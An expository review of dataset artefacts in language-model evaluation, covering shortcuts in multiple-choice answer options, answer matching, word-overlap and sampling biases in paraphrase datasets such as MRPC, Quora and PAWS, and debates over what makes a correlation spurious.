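In multiple choice, the wrong options serve as distractors, and showing the correct answer alongside them creates a further problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how this differs from answering an open question. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. To answer an open question, a model has to produce a member of A. In multiple choice, it receives one member of A together with several wrong answers, and it only has to tell which one is correct.

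One way to compare the difficulty of two tasks is to ask whether a perfect solver of one could also solve the other. By this test, choosing the correct answer from several options is easier than checking whether a proposed answer is correct. A perfect checker could solve every multiple-choice question by checking each option in turn. A perfect chooser could not necessarily check a single answer, because it relies on one of its options being correct, and the single answer may be wrong.

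If a question has only one correct answer, producing that answer is at least as hard as checking one, since a system that always produced the correct answer could check a proposed answer by comparing it with its own. This reasoning fails for questions with many correct answers. For instance, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures, but it can be very hard to tell whether two given networks differ in structure.

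Eltahir and colleagues measured how much the options help when the model is also given the question. They pooled the options from several questions about one passage into a single list and had the model match each question with its answer. Accuracy should not fall if the model can find the answers without elimination, but it will fall if the model had been ruling out weak options, because the list now contains plausible answers to the other questions. The researchers call this loss the "elimination credit".

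On QuALITY, a test with long passages, the researchers pooled the options from five questions, four per question, into one list. Compared with ordinary multiple choice, the strongest of eleven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24. The length of the list did not cause these drops, since every model scored at least as well as it had under ordinary multiple choice when the researchers kept the length but filled the list with correct answers to unrelated questions.

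### Correct answers from the options alone

A stricter test, the choices-only baseline, removes the question and leaves only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that prompted language models given only the options beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without the question, and tested it on items it had not seen in training.

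| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | 83 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 87 | 25 |
| GoldenSwag | 93 | 25 |
| MMLU | 39 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 10 |
| SuperGPQA | 34 | 10 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its makers revised it after Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules, such as picking the odd one out, often gave the correct answer. Each question now has one correct and one incorrect option, so there is no odd one out to pick, but a fine-tuned model still scored 83 percent. A model would get the same score if it recognised the correct answer to two thirds of the questions and guessed at random on the rest.

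The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. GoldenSwag is a subset that other researchers selected to reduce such problems. When given only the options, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better. Evidently, removing the cues that prompted models use can leave others that a fine-tuned model can learn to use.

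Such cues arise partly because the correct and incorrect options often have different authors. If the wrong options share a style that the correct one lacks, a model can learn to recognise that style. MMLU's questions come largely from human exams. MMLU-Pro's creators used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten. This made guessing much less effective, yet the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose slightly, from 39 to 41 percent.

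These scores measure how well a trained model can separate correct options from incorrect ones. As Chandak and colleagues point out, a model might not rely on the same cues when it can see the question. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

### Inferring the missing question

A model may also choose the correct answer without seeing the question by inferring what the question was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that this is a skill, not a flaw, and compare it to the informed guesses of a student who knows part of the material.

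One study tested twelve language models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 56 percent on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering usually raised accuracy when they could see the question. Without the question, it raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and longer reasoning helped little. Stronger reasoning therefore did not seem to make models much better at exploiting the options.

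The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) from three models on ARC. The five strategies they identified were recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements, looking for patterns, guessing the original question and using a shallow cue. In one example of a shallow cue, a model chose "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. The other four strategies use the kind of knowledge or reasoning that the questions are supposed to test.

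In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It compared a possible question about each property, rated the one about renewable resources as more likely to appear in an exam, and chose trees. This required knowledge of which resources are renewable, the same knowledge needed to answer the real question.

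Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the model's guessed questions matched the real ones. On ARC, 83 percent matched when the model had chosen the correct option and 9 percent when it had not. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. They concluded that choices-only accuracy alone cannot show that a dataset or a model is flawed.

This argument depends on the traces reflecting how the models chose their answers, which the researchers checked in three ways. Models mostly kept the same answer with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 correctly identified the chosen option from the trace more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct one, the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

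The traces passed, but the researchers call them only "soft evidence", which seems right because a trace can support an answer without being the reason for it. The gap between 83 and 9 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that chose "trees" because of a shallow cue and then made up a question to fit might well arrive at the real question, since it would be working back from the correct answer. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, though none of the guesses was an exact copy.

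Chandak and colleagues trained a model on each dataset's own items, while Balepur and colleagues prompted large models without such training. The large models' traces therefore cannot show why a small fine-tuned model scores 93 percent on GoldenSwag.

Apart from the measurements, the disagreement is about what the test is for. A model that infers the question from the answer options and then answers it has shown some knowledge of science, which is relevant if the test is meant to measure that knowledge. But if the test is meant to show whether a model can answer an open question, the options provide help that a user's question would not, however skilfully the model uses them.

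### Counting shortcuts item by item

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction between cues and inference into a test for individual items. Three strong models from 2025 are given only the options, and each chooses an answer and guesses the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guessed question does not match, with the verdict decided by at least two of the three.

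In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the soda can is correct. A model could choose it because it is the only drink, and might then guess that the question was about drinks. The real question is about recycling, so the guess would not match and the item would count as having a shortcut.

But a model could also infer from the other three options, which do not break down naturally, that the question was about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The answer would be the same, but the guessed question would match the real one, so the item would not count as having a shortcut.

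This rule greatly reduces the number of suspect items. On TruthfulQA, the prompted models chose correctly without the question 83 percent of the time, which happens to match the score of Chandak and colleagues' classifier, but only 6 percent of the items counted as having shortcuts, compared with 12 percent for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro and 31 percent for HellaSwag.

Removing the items with shortcuts also left the ranking of ten models on twelve benchmarks unchanged. When the models could see the question, they were not generally more accurate on those items than on the others, which suggests that they were not exploiting the cues.

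The judging model agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of items, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64 percent, so low counts such as the 6 percent rate are only approximate. The rule can also miss real shortcuts. If the options are full sentences that repeat most of the question, any model can guess the question, but it may still choose between the options by their style. The test also does not cover cues that only a fine-tuned model would learn.

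When a reasoning trace reveals a shallow cue, an author may be able to repair the item. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question about which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly chose the bottle. This is only one item, but the repair follows an established rule that exam writers should keep all the options similar in content.

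### Answer matching and its costs

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model compares it with the recorded answer. The second model only has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which does not require knowledge of the subject.

The first test of the method used difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Agreement with the program was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Matching by a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97. A far larger model that judged responses without seeing the recorded answer scored 0.72. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the correct option for problems they could not solve without the options.

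The researchers then graded about 800 responses by hand on each of the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Recent models judged whether responses matched the correct answer about as consistently as two people did. Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 percent across the models, and the rankings of some models changed.

Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost about the same in total as evaluating them by multiple choice, and less with some matching models. The evaluated models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions because they often solved the problem first, then went back over the options if none matched their answer.

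The main drawback is that many questions are lost. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and others have several good answers. Keeping only specific questions with a single correct answer removed more than half of the items and shifted the balance of subjects towards science and mathematics, where such questions are more common. A benchmark converted this way may therefore cover a narrower range of knowledge than the original. Dataset makers could avoid some of this by writing more specific questions or recording several acceptable answers, but both take work. The pooling method of Eltahir and colleagues keeps the original options and needs no second model, but it still lets a model recognise an answer instead of producing one.

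Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarisation, which have too many good answers to list. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague response or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

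## Paraphrase data: word overlap and the sampling of pairs

Workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses specifically for the dataset, and their writing habits created links between wording and label. Most paraphrase datasets instead use sentences that people wrote for other reasons, such as reporting the news or asking a question online. Their artefacts come mainly from how the sentences are chosen for pairing. Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so dataset builders have to search for likely paraphrases, and their search method can make the label predictable.

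### Pairs from the news and from Quora

*Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which comes from two years of online news. A program grouped articles by topic and searched each group for pairs of sentences that might report the same thing. The two sentences had to share at least three words and be of similar length. They also had to differ by at least eight added or deleted words, to exclude near-copies.

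A classifier that relied largely on shared words and synonyms then selected likely paraphrases from 49,375 candidates. The researchers set it to accept too many pairs so that the data would include near misses. Human judges read 5,801 of the selected pairs and accepted 67 percent as equivalent.

Quora Question Pairs contains over 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, a website where users answer each other's questions. Quora wants a single page for each distinct question, so it needs to detect duplicates. Iyer, Dandekar and Csernai (2017) report in *First Quora Dataset Release* that the original sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. They also warn that the dataset is not representative of the questions people ask on Quora.

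### Word overlap as a clue

Non-paraphrases collected in these ways tend to share fewer words than paraphrases do, because two questions with different meanings usually mention different things. People seldom write two sentences that use the same words to mean different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He found only about 1,000 pairs in the Quora dataset in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80 percent of those were paraphrases.

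Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019), in *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, measured how much the wording differed within each pair and split each dataset at the median. Their counts imply that 53 percent of pairs in the more similar half of Quora are paraphrases, compared with 21 percent in the less similar half. In MRPC, the figures are 83 and 52 percent.

Word overlap is a weaker clue than these gaps suggest. A program that labelled the more similar half of the pairs paraphrases and the rest non-paraphrases would be right about 66 percent of the time on Quora and 65 percent on MRPC. Always giving the more common label would be right 63 percent of the time on Quora and 67 percent on MRPC. In MRPC, even the non-paraphrases often share many words, because the program that collected the pairs required some overlap.

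Combining surface features can make a classifier more accurate. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) used 15 features, including the share of overlapping words and the difference in length. Their classifier scored 73.9 percent on MRPC, while a neural network that was given the sentences themselves had scored 70.6 percent.

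Some pairs go against the pattern that duplicates share more words. "What is meant by 'e' in mathematics?" and "What is meant by mathematics?" are not duplicates, although they share most of their words. "Which is the best way to learn coding?" and "How do you learn to program?" are duplicates that share few words. Peinelt and her co-authors relabelled 100 Quora pairs, and on the 31 that went against the pattern, they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model's errors on such pairs partly reflect debatable labels.

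### Predicting the label from how often a question recurs

In Quora's data, a program can often predict whether two questions are labelled as duplicates without using their text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave a classifier only three numbers for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. On a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates, the classifier scored 79.6 percent and a neural network given the text of the questions scored 82.6 percent.

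A pair is usually a duplicate if both questions occur many times, and usually not if one occurs often and the other rarely. The researchers suspect that this pattern comes from the non-duplicates added to balance the data, since the "related questions" in them may appear only once or twice. They could not confirm this without the full details of Quora's sampling. The same three numbers were nearly useless on MRPC, where they gave 66.7 percent accuracy against a majority baseline of 66.5 percent.

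This is a form of selection bias, in which the way items enter a sample distorts the relationships within it. The regularity would not hold for two new questions from outside the dataset. Competitors in a public contest on the Quora data used such counts deliberately. An ordinary model sees only the text of the two questions, though, so it might seem unaffected.

To check, the researchers trained a neural network on Quora's pairs without giving it the counts. They then paired each distinct question in the training data with itself, producing about 518,000 pairs that are duplicates by definition. The network wrongly labelled about one in ten of them "not duplicate", and it gave lower scores to pairs made from questions that had occurred only once. It had apparently learned to associate certain questions with that label.

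The researchers' remedy was to give more weight to pairs whose label goes against the counts. When the two labels are equally common overall, the weight is

weight = 1 / p(label | counts)

If 90 of 100 pairs with particular counts are duplicates, each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each non-duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer predict the label.

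Weighting the test set this way reduced accuracy from the counts alone from 79.6 to 54.4 percent. The accuracy of the network trained without weights fell from 84.0 to 78.8 percent, so most of it did not depend on the counts. A network trained with the weights scored 80.1 percent on the weighted test and made fewer errors on the identical questions, though it still rejected about 7 percent of them. The method can only correct for a bias that someone has identified and measured.

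### Same words, different meaning

Natural text contains few pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, so Zhang, Baldridge and He created such pairs for PAWS. Their program labels each word by its type, such as adjective or place name, and then refills each position with words of the same type from the same sentence. For example, it can swap the place names in "flights from New York to Florida" to produce "flights from Florida to New York". A language model scores the results, and the program keeps only those that are about as natural as the original. About 3 percent of source sentences produced a usable candidate, and people then corrected or rejected the new sentences.

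Swapping words usually changes the meaning. Raters judged 67 percent of the swapped Quora pairs and 88 percent of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases. To get more paraphrases with high overlap, the researchers used back-translation, which machine-translates a sentence into German and back. This can move a phrase or replace a word, as when "formed the rock band" becomes "founded the rock band". About 95 percent of these pairs were paraphrases. The researchers back-translated only the Wikipedia sentences, so the Quora part of PAWS remained unbalanced, with 31 percent paraphrases.

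"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" tests six models on 677 pairs from the Quora part of its PAWS dataset, first after training them on the original Quora pairs, then after adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| Model | Takes context into account | Compares words across the pair | Accuracy on Quora (%) | On PAWS, before (%) | On PAWS, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
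| Bag of words | no | no | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | yes | no | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | yes | no | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | no | yes | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | yes | yes | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | yes | yes | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31 percent on PAWS, so the "before" scores are what one would expect from models that accept almost any pair with the same words. After the extra training, only DIIN and BERT beat the roughly 69 percent that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5 percent, so the original test could not distinguish a model that accounts for word order from one that largely ignores it. Inference models can learn a similar overlap rule, which the HANS test targets.

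The improvement depended partly on where the sentences came from. The researchers scored DIIN on how well it ranked paraphrases above non-paraphrases, with 100 as a perfect score. On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, DIIN scored 46 after training on Quora alone, 71 with PAWS pairs from Quora added, and 93 with PAWS pairs from Wikipedia added instead.

A model trained only on PAWS can also mistake ordinary non-paraphrases for paraphrases. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and tested it on ten datasets. It made errors on only 15 percent of PAWS-X, a translated version of PAWS. But it labelled as paraphrases 32 percent of a set of neutral or contradictory SNLI pairs, and 47 percent of sentence pairs that people had rated as clearly different in meaning. Nearly every pair in PAWS has high overlap, so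 the training data included few ordinary non-paraphrases.

The researchers replaced one sentence with a random one in some of the non-paraphrase pairs. Doing this for a quarter of those pairs lowered the average error from 27.5 to 26.3 percent, but doing it for three quarters raised the error to 36.8 percent, perhaps because the model could then reject most non-paraphrases just by detecting an unrelated topic.

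PAWS fills only one of the gaps in the older data. MRPC required the sentences in each pair to share at least three words, which excluded paraphrases with entirely different wording, the kind Dolan and Brockett considered most interesting. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addresses this gap by collecting paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

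### Three meanings of "paraphrase"

All three datasets have a yes/no label, but "yes" means something different in each. In Quora's data, it means two questions have the same intent, so one page of answers can serve both. For example, a question asking for the most populous American state is a duplicate of one asking which state has the most people.

In MRPC, "yes" means that two news sentences say roughly the same thing. The judges accepted two sentences saying that Charles O. Prince would succeed Mr. Weill as equivalent, although only one described Prince as Weill's "longtime confidant". Dolan and Brockett chose this loose standard because a strict one would have left them with almost identical sentences. The judges saw general tags in place of details such as days and sums of money, so they could not reject a pair because the amounts differed. They agreed on 84 percent of pairs, and attempts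 to make the instructions more precise mostly lowered agreement.

In PAWS, "yes" means that the two sentences have the same meaning despite a change in word order or a small change in wording. They share nearly all their words, so the label usually depends on whether those words relate to each other in the same way in both sentences.

One pair from the making of PAWS shows how standards for paraphrase differ. The first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swaps the centuries. Under Quora's definition the pair is probably a duplicate, because one comparison of the two periods would answer both questions. MRPC's judges, who had to decide whether two sentences "mean the same thing" at a high level, would probably have accepted it too. But three of the five PAWS raters said it was not a paraphrase. The questions differ in which century's music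 is to be explained, which matters if small changes in meaning count. Because the raters were split, the researchers left the pair out of their experiments.

Individual labels do not always follow these definitions. In a copy of the Quora data on Hugging Face, requests for "innovative" and "innovative and useful" Java project ideas are labelled as duplicates. Questions about getting rid of "acne and scars" and "pimples and scars" are labelled as non-duplicates, although the same advice would largely answer both.

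The differences affect models as well. Michail and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small language model, about the same pairs in three ways. On MRPC, its error rate was 24 percent when the prompt asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", 38 percent for "expressing the same content" and 46 percent for "semantically equivalent". Always answering yes would give 33 percent. MRPC's judges were also asked about semantic equivalence, but their guidelines told them to interpret it loosely, which presumably explains why that wording produced the most errors. On PAWS-X, "paraphrases" produced the most errors, at 45 percent, and "expressing the same content" the fewest, at 38 percent.

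A low score can therefore mean that a model applies a different standard from the dataset's, which also matters when interpreting ALIGN's paraphrase scores. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that a yes/no label does not show what changed between two texts. He proposes labelling the kinds of change instead, and reports that models trained this way detect Quora duplicates better than models trained on yes/no pairs.

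### Word overlap in current models

Research on other datasets suggests that shared words still cause errors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts for search and comparison. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. A model succeeded if the embeddings of the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third.

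Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3, were almost perfect when the third sentence differed in a name or other entity. They did much worse when it differed in an attribute, such as colour, or in a relation, such as who did something to whom. Reversing the direction of a flight changes a relation.

These models represent each sentence separately, so the result does not show how well a language model would do reading both together. *FrameBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this, since it has language models pick the correct sentence from a pair. Pairs with similar wording were harder for the models than pairs without that restriction, although the effect was weaker in Japanese than in English. The order of the two sentences also noticeably affected accuracy for most of the models.

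## When a correlation between wording and label is spurious

The word "sleeping" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of crowdworkers' habits, while "experts" predicts sentience in SPR because experts are sentient. A classifier can exploit either link without using the premise, but only the first looks like an accident of how people made the data. Researchers call such links spurious correlations, but they disagree about which ones qualify.

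Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found that researchers use "spurious" in three ways. Some call a correlation spurious if the word has no real connection to the label, as with "cat" and contradiction. Others mean that the correlation fails to carry over to new contexts. The strictest usage covers every correlation between a single word and a label. The same correlation can be spurious in one sense but not another. For example, "amazing" has a real connection to positive labels because it usually expresses praise, but it misleads in a sarcastic review.

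### The argument against every single-word correlation

The strict usage comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a text lies in how its words combine, and each word alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole.
2. In a task that tests language understanding, the label should therefore depend on combinations of words.
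3. So no single word should make one label more likely than another.
4. If a word does predict the label in a dataset, a model can profit from it without understanding, and the correlation is spurious.

They call a task that meets the third condition a competency problem. Given any word, each label must have probability 1/2 if there are two labels, or 1/3 if there are three, as in SNLI.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" predicts praise in real film reviews. A company that wants to sort reviews accurately should use this correlation. But a competent speaker knows that the word also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not judge a review by it alone. A researcher testing whether a program understands how people express sentiment must therefore remove the correlation.

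The step to the third claim is the weakest. A speaker who would not rely on "amazing" alone may still treat it as evidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that readers constantly fill in what a text leaves out with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and that this ability is part of understanding. Some gifts disappoint, but a dataset in which gifts pleased and annoyed people equally often would leave out the useful fact that gifts usually please.

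The argument also seems to extend beyond single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model could still memorise that "very good" is positive and misjudge "not very good". If a word is spurious because it is misleading in some contexts, so is a pair of words or a longer combination. A model could learn nothing from a dataset without any such correlations. Gardner and colleagues concede that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

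### A model of biased collection

Even if the strict standard is right, people will rarely produce data that meet it. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of a worker who writes items with two possible labels. The worker's drafts are balanced, so half of those containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. But "amazing" feels odd in a negative review, so the worker discards such a draft with probability r and starts again. As a result, most of the finished reviews containing "amazing" are positive. The researchers claim only that the model's results resemble those of many real biases, not that people actually work this way.

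All the positive drafts with "amazing" survive, and a share 1 − r of the negative ones. The probability that a surviving item with the word is positive is therefore

p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2)(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Replacement drafts go through the same filter, so they don't change the probability that a kept draft with "amazing" is positive, which is 1/(2 − r). This probability is 1/2 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. Suppose r = 0.5 and the worker writes 1,000 drafts with "amazing", half of them positive. All 500 positive drafts are kept and 250 of the negative ones are discarded, so 500 of the remaining 750 are positive, which is two thirds, or 1/(2 − 0.5).

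Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Suppose the dataset has n items with the word. If the items are independent, the share of them that is positive varies around p with the usual binomial variance:

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

For r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 4.7 percentage points at n = 100 and 0.47 points at n = 10,000. A larger dataset brings the observed share closer to 66.7 percent, not 50 percent.

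Hiring more workers reduces spurious correlations only if the workers' biases differ. One worker may be reluctant to use "amazing" in negative examples and another in positive ones, and these biases may cancel out. But if all the workers read the same sample answers, they may share a habit that adding more workers won't remove.

### Testing whether a word is biased

The same reasoning gives a test for artefacts. Let p₀ be the label's share if the word carried no information, and p̂ its observed share among the n items with the word. The z-statistic expresses the difference in standard errors:

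z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a word goes with one of two labels 55 percent of the time. At n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, so z = 0.05/0.05 = 1, a difference that often arises by chance. At n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.005 and z = 10, which almost never happens by chance. The bias is the same size in both cases. Under the model above, a worker who discards only about 18 percent of the unwanted drafts would produce it.

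Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all of the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI. At a significance level of 1 percent, about 280 of them would look biased by chance alone. They therefore used the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance level by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5.

Poliak and colleagues' word counts for SNLI hypotheses show how the test works for common and rare words. The z values below come from the formula with p₀ = 1/3 and are only rough for the rarest words.

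| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with that label | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 1.00 | 10.2 |
| no | contradiction | 31 | 0.84 | 6.0 |
| mom | neutral | 17 | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 3.2 |

"Nobody" and "opposing" both occur with only one label, so without smoothing their PMI would be about the same. Only "Nobody" occurs often enough to pass the test.

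The test also detects frequent words that are only slightly correlated with one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment". Gardner and colleagues found many more biased words than a ranking by PMI would suggest.

A high z means that a correlation almost certainly exists, but in a large dataset even a tiny correlation can have a high z. To test whether models learn these correlations, the researchers used a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that was fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it a single word as one of the two input texts and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. One-word inputs are unlike anything in SNLI, so the other words in a full sentence might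 override this effect.

The researchers ran the same test on the grammatical task of deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. Some combinations of verb and preposition strongly predicted the answer, but the researchers did not treat every such correlation as an artefact. After "have", for instance, a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, as in "have a fear of heights", because English allows hardly anything else. The researchers had to use their knowledge of English to recognise this, because the z-statistic cannot show it.

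### Informative words and invariant labels

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that identifying harmful correlations requires domain knowledge. The paper distinguishes two properties that are conflated by the strict definition, which counts any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. A word is informative if it predicts the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing only that word would not change the label.

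Eisenstein illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that, of 100 reviews, 40 praise pizza, 10 criticise pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticise sushi. Then 80 percent of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, so the word is informative about the label. But the label is invariant to the word, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a positive review leaves it positive. The correlation would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

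A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose reviewers express praise equally often with "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and criticism equally often with "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", turns "was delicious" from praise into criticism.

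This second dataset meets the strict standard, but people don't write like that. They usually call a meal they enjoyed delicious, without any bias or carelessness. Even in this tiny language, three separate balances must hold at once for every word to be uninformative about the label, and a richer grammar would require many more. Almost every real dataset therefore fails the strict standard, so the standard is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

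Eisenstein would concentrate on words that predict a label even though changing them would not change the label, since these correlations are the most likely to fail on new data. How often reviewers praise pizza can easily change from one dataset to another, whereas the meaning of "delicious" seldom does. Word counts cannot identify these words because they do not show whether changing a word would change the label. Identifying them requires knowing, for example, that the identity of the actors should not affect whether a film review is positive.

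### "Amazing", "not" and "animal"

The two views differ on "amazing". Replacing it with "dull" in a film review usually changes the label, so the correlation comes from the word's meaning and Eisenstein would not treat it as a threat. His view is more useful for someone building a review classifier. The strict view is a better warning for someone who claims that a program can handle negation and sarcasm, because a program that merely counted words like "amazing" might do well on ordinary reviews.

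"Not" in a contradiction is harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, ask whether a feature is necessary for a label (changing it would probably change the label) and whether it is sufficient (adding it would probably produce the label). A director's name in a film review is neither, but "not" is often necessary for a contradiction. In one of their examples, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", and removing "not" removes the contradiction.

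The word "not" in a hypothesis does not guarantee a contradiction, since a premise can also entail a negated hypothesis. Even when a hypothesis containing "not" does contradict the premise, the contradiction may not depend on that word. For example, if the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction is between "happy" and "angrily".

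Joshi and colleagues point out that negation correlates with contradiction in inference data for two reasons. Negation changes what a sentence means, and workers also inserted it out of habit when they needed a contradiction. The habit makes the correlation stronger than meaning alone would, but a model that ignored "not" altogether would be worse. The error is treating the word as enough to determine the label. Eisenstein admits that neither informativeness nor invariance separates a negation from an ordinary adjective, although "not" was one of the words that first drew attention to artefacts.

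The strict view is stronger for the word "animal". SNLI's sample hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from its caption about two running dogs partly because dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting such items could keep a model from learning that fact. But without the premise, "animals" predicts entailment only because the workers tended to generalise. The same hypothesis would not follow from a caption about a parked car.

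Changing "animals" to "cats" would change the label of the original pair, so a test of invariance would not flag the word. The strict standard would rightly flag it, because entailment is a relation between two texts and "animals" appears in only one. The knowledge worth testing is the link between "dogs" in the premise and "animals" in the hypothesis. How that link affects the label depends on the rest of the sentence, since "There are no dogs in the yard" does not entail "There are no animals in the yard".

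### What a partial-input baseline can reveal

A partial-input baseline applies a similar standard to a whole text instead of a word. A score above the majority baseline shows only that the text contains information about the label. Researchers have often drawn further conclusions from such scores about where the information comes from, whether a dataset is clean, and what ordinary models do.

The information may be knowledge of the world, as with SPR's sentient experts. Poliak and colleagues cite an older view that entailment is only of interest when the hypothesis is not already a known fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", which needs no premise. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues found that what a model's success without the question implies depends on how it picks the right option, for instance by inferring the question.

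A weak baseline can also miss this kind of knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets, so the wording contained no obvious cues. Yet large language models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance without the passages, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

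A low score does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets to demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. In one, they copied every SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"), and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because it is given the same sentence with three different labels, while a model that also has the premise can read the answer from it.

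A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they designed another that neither baseline can detect. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
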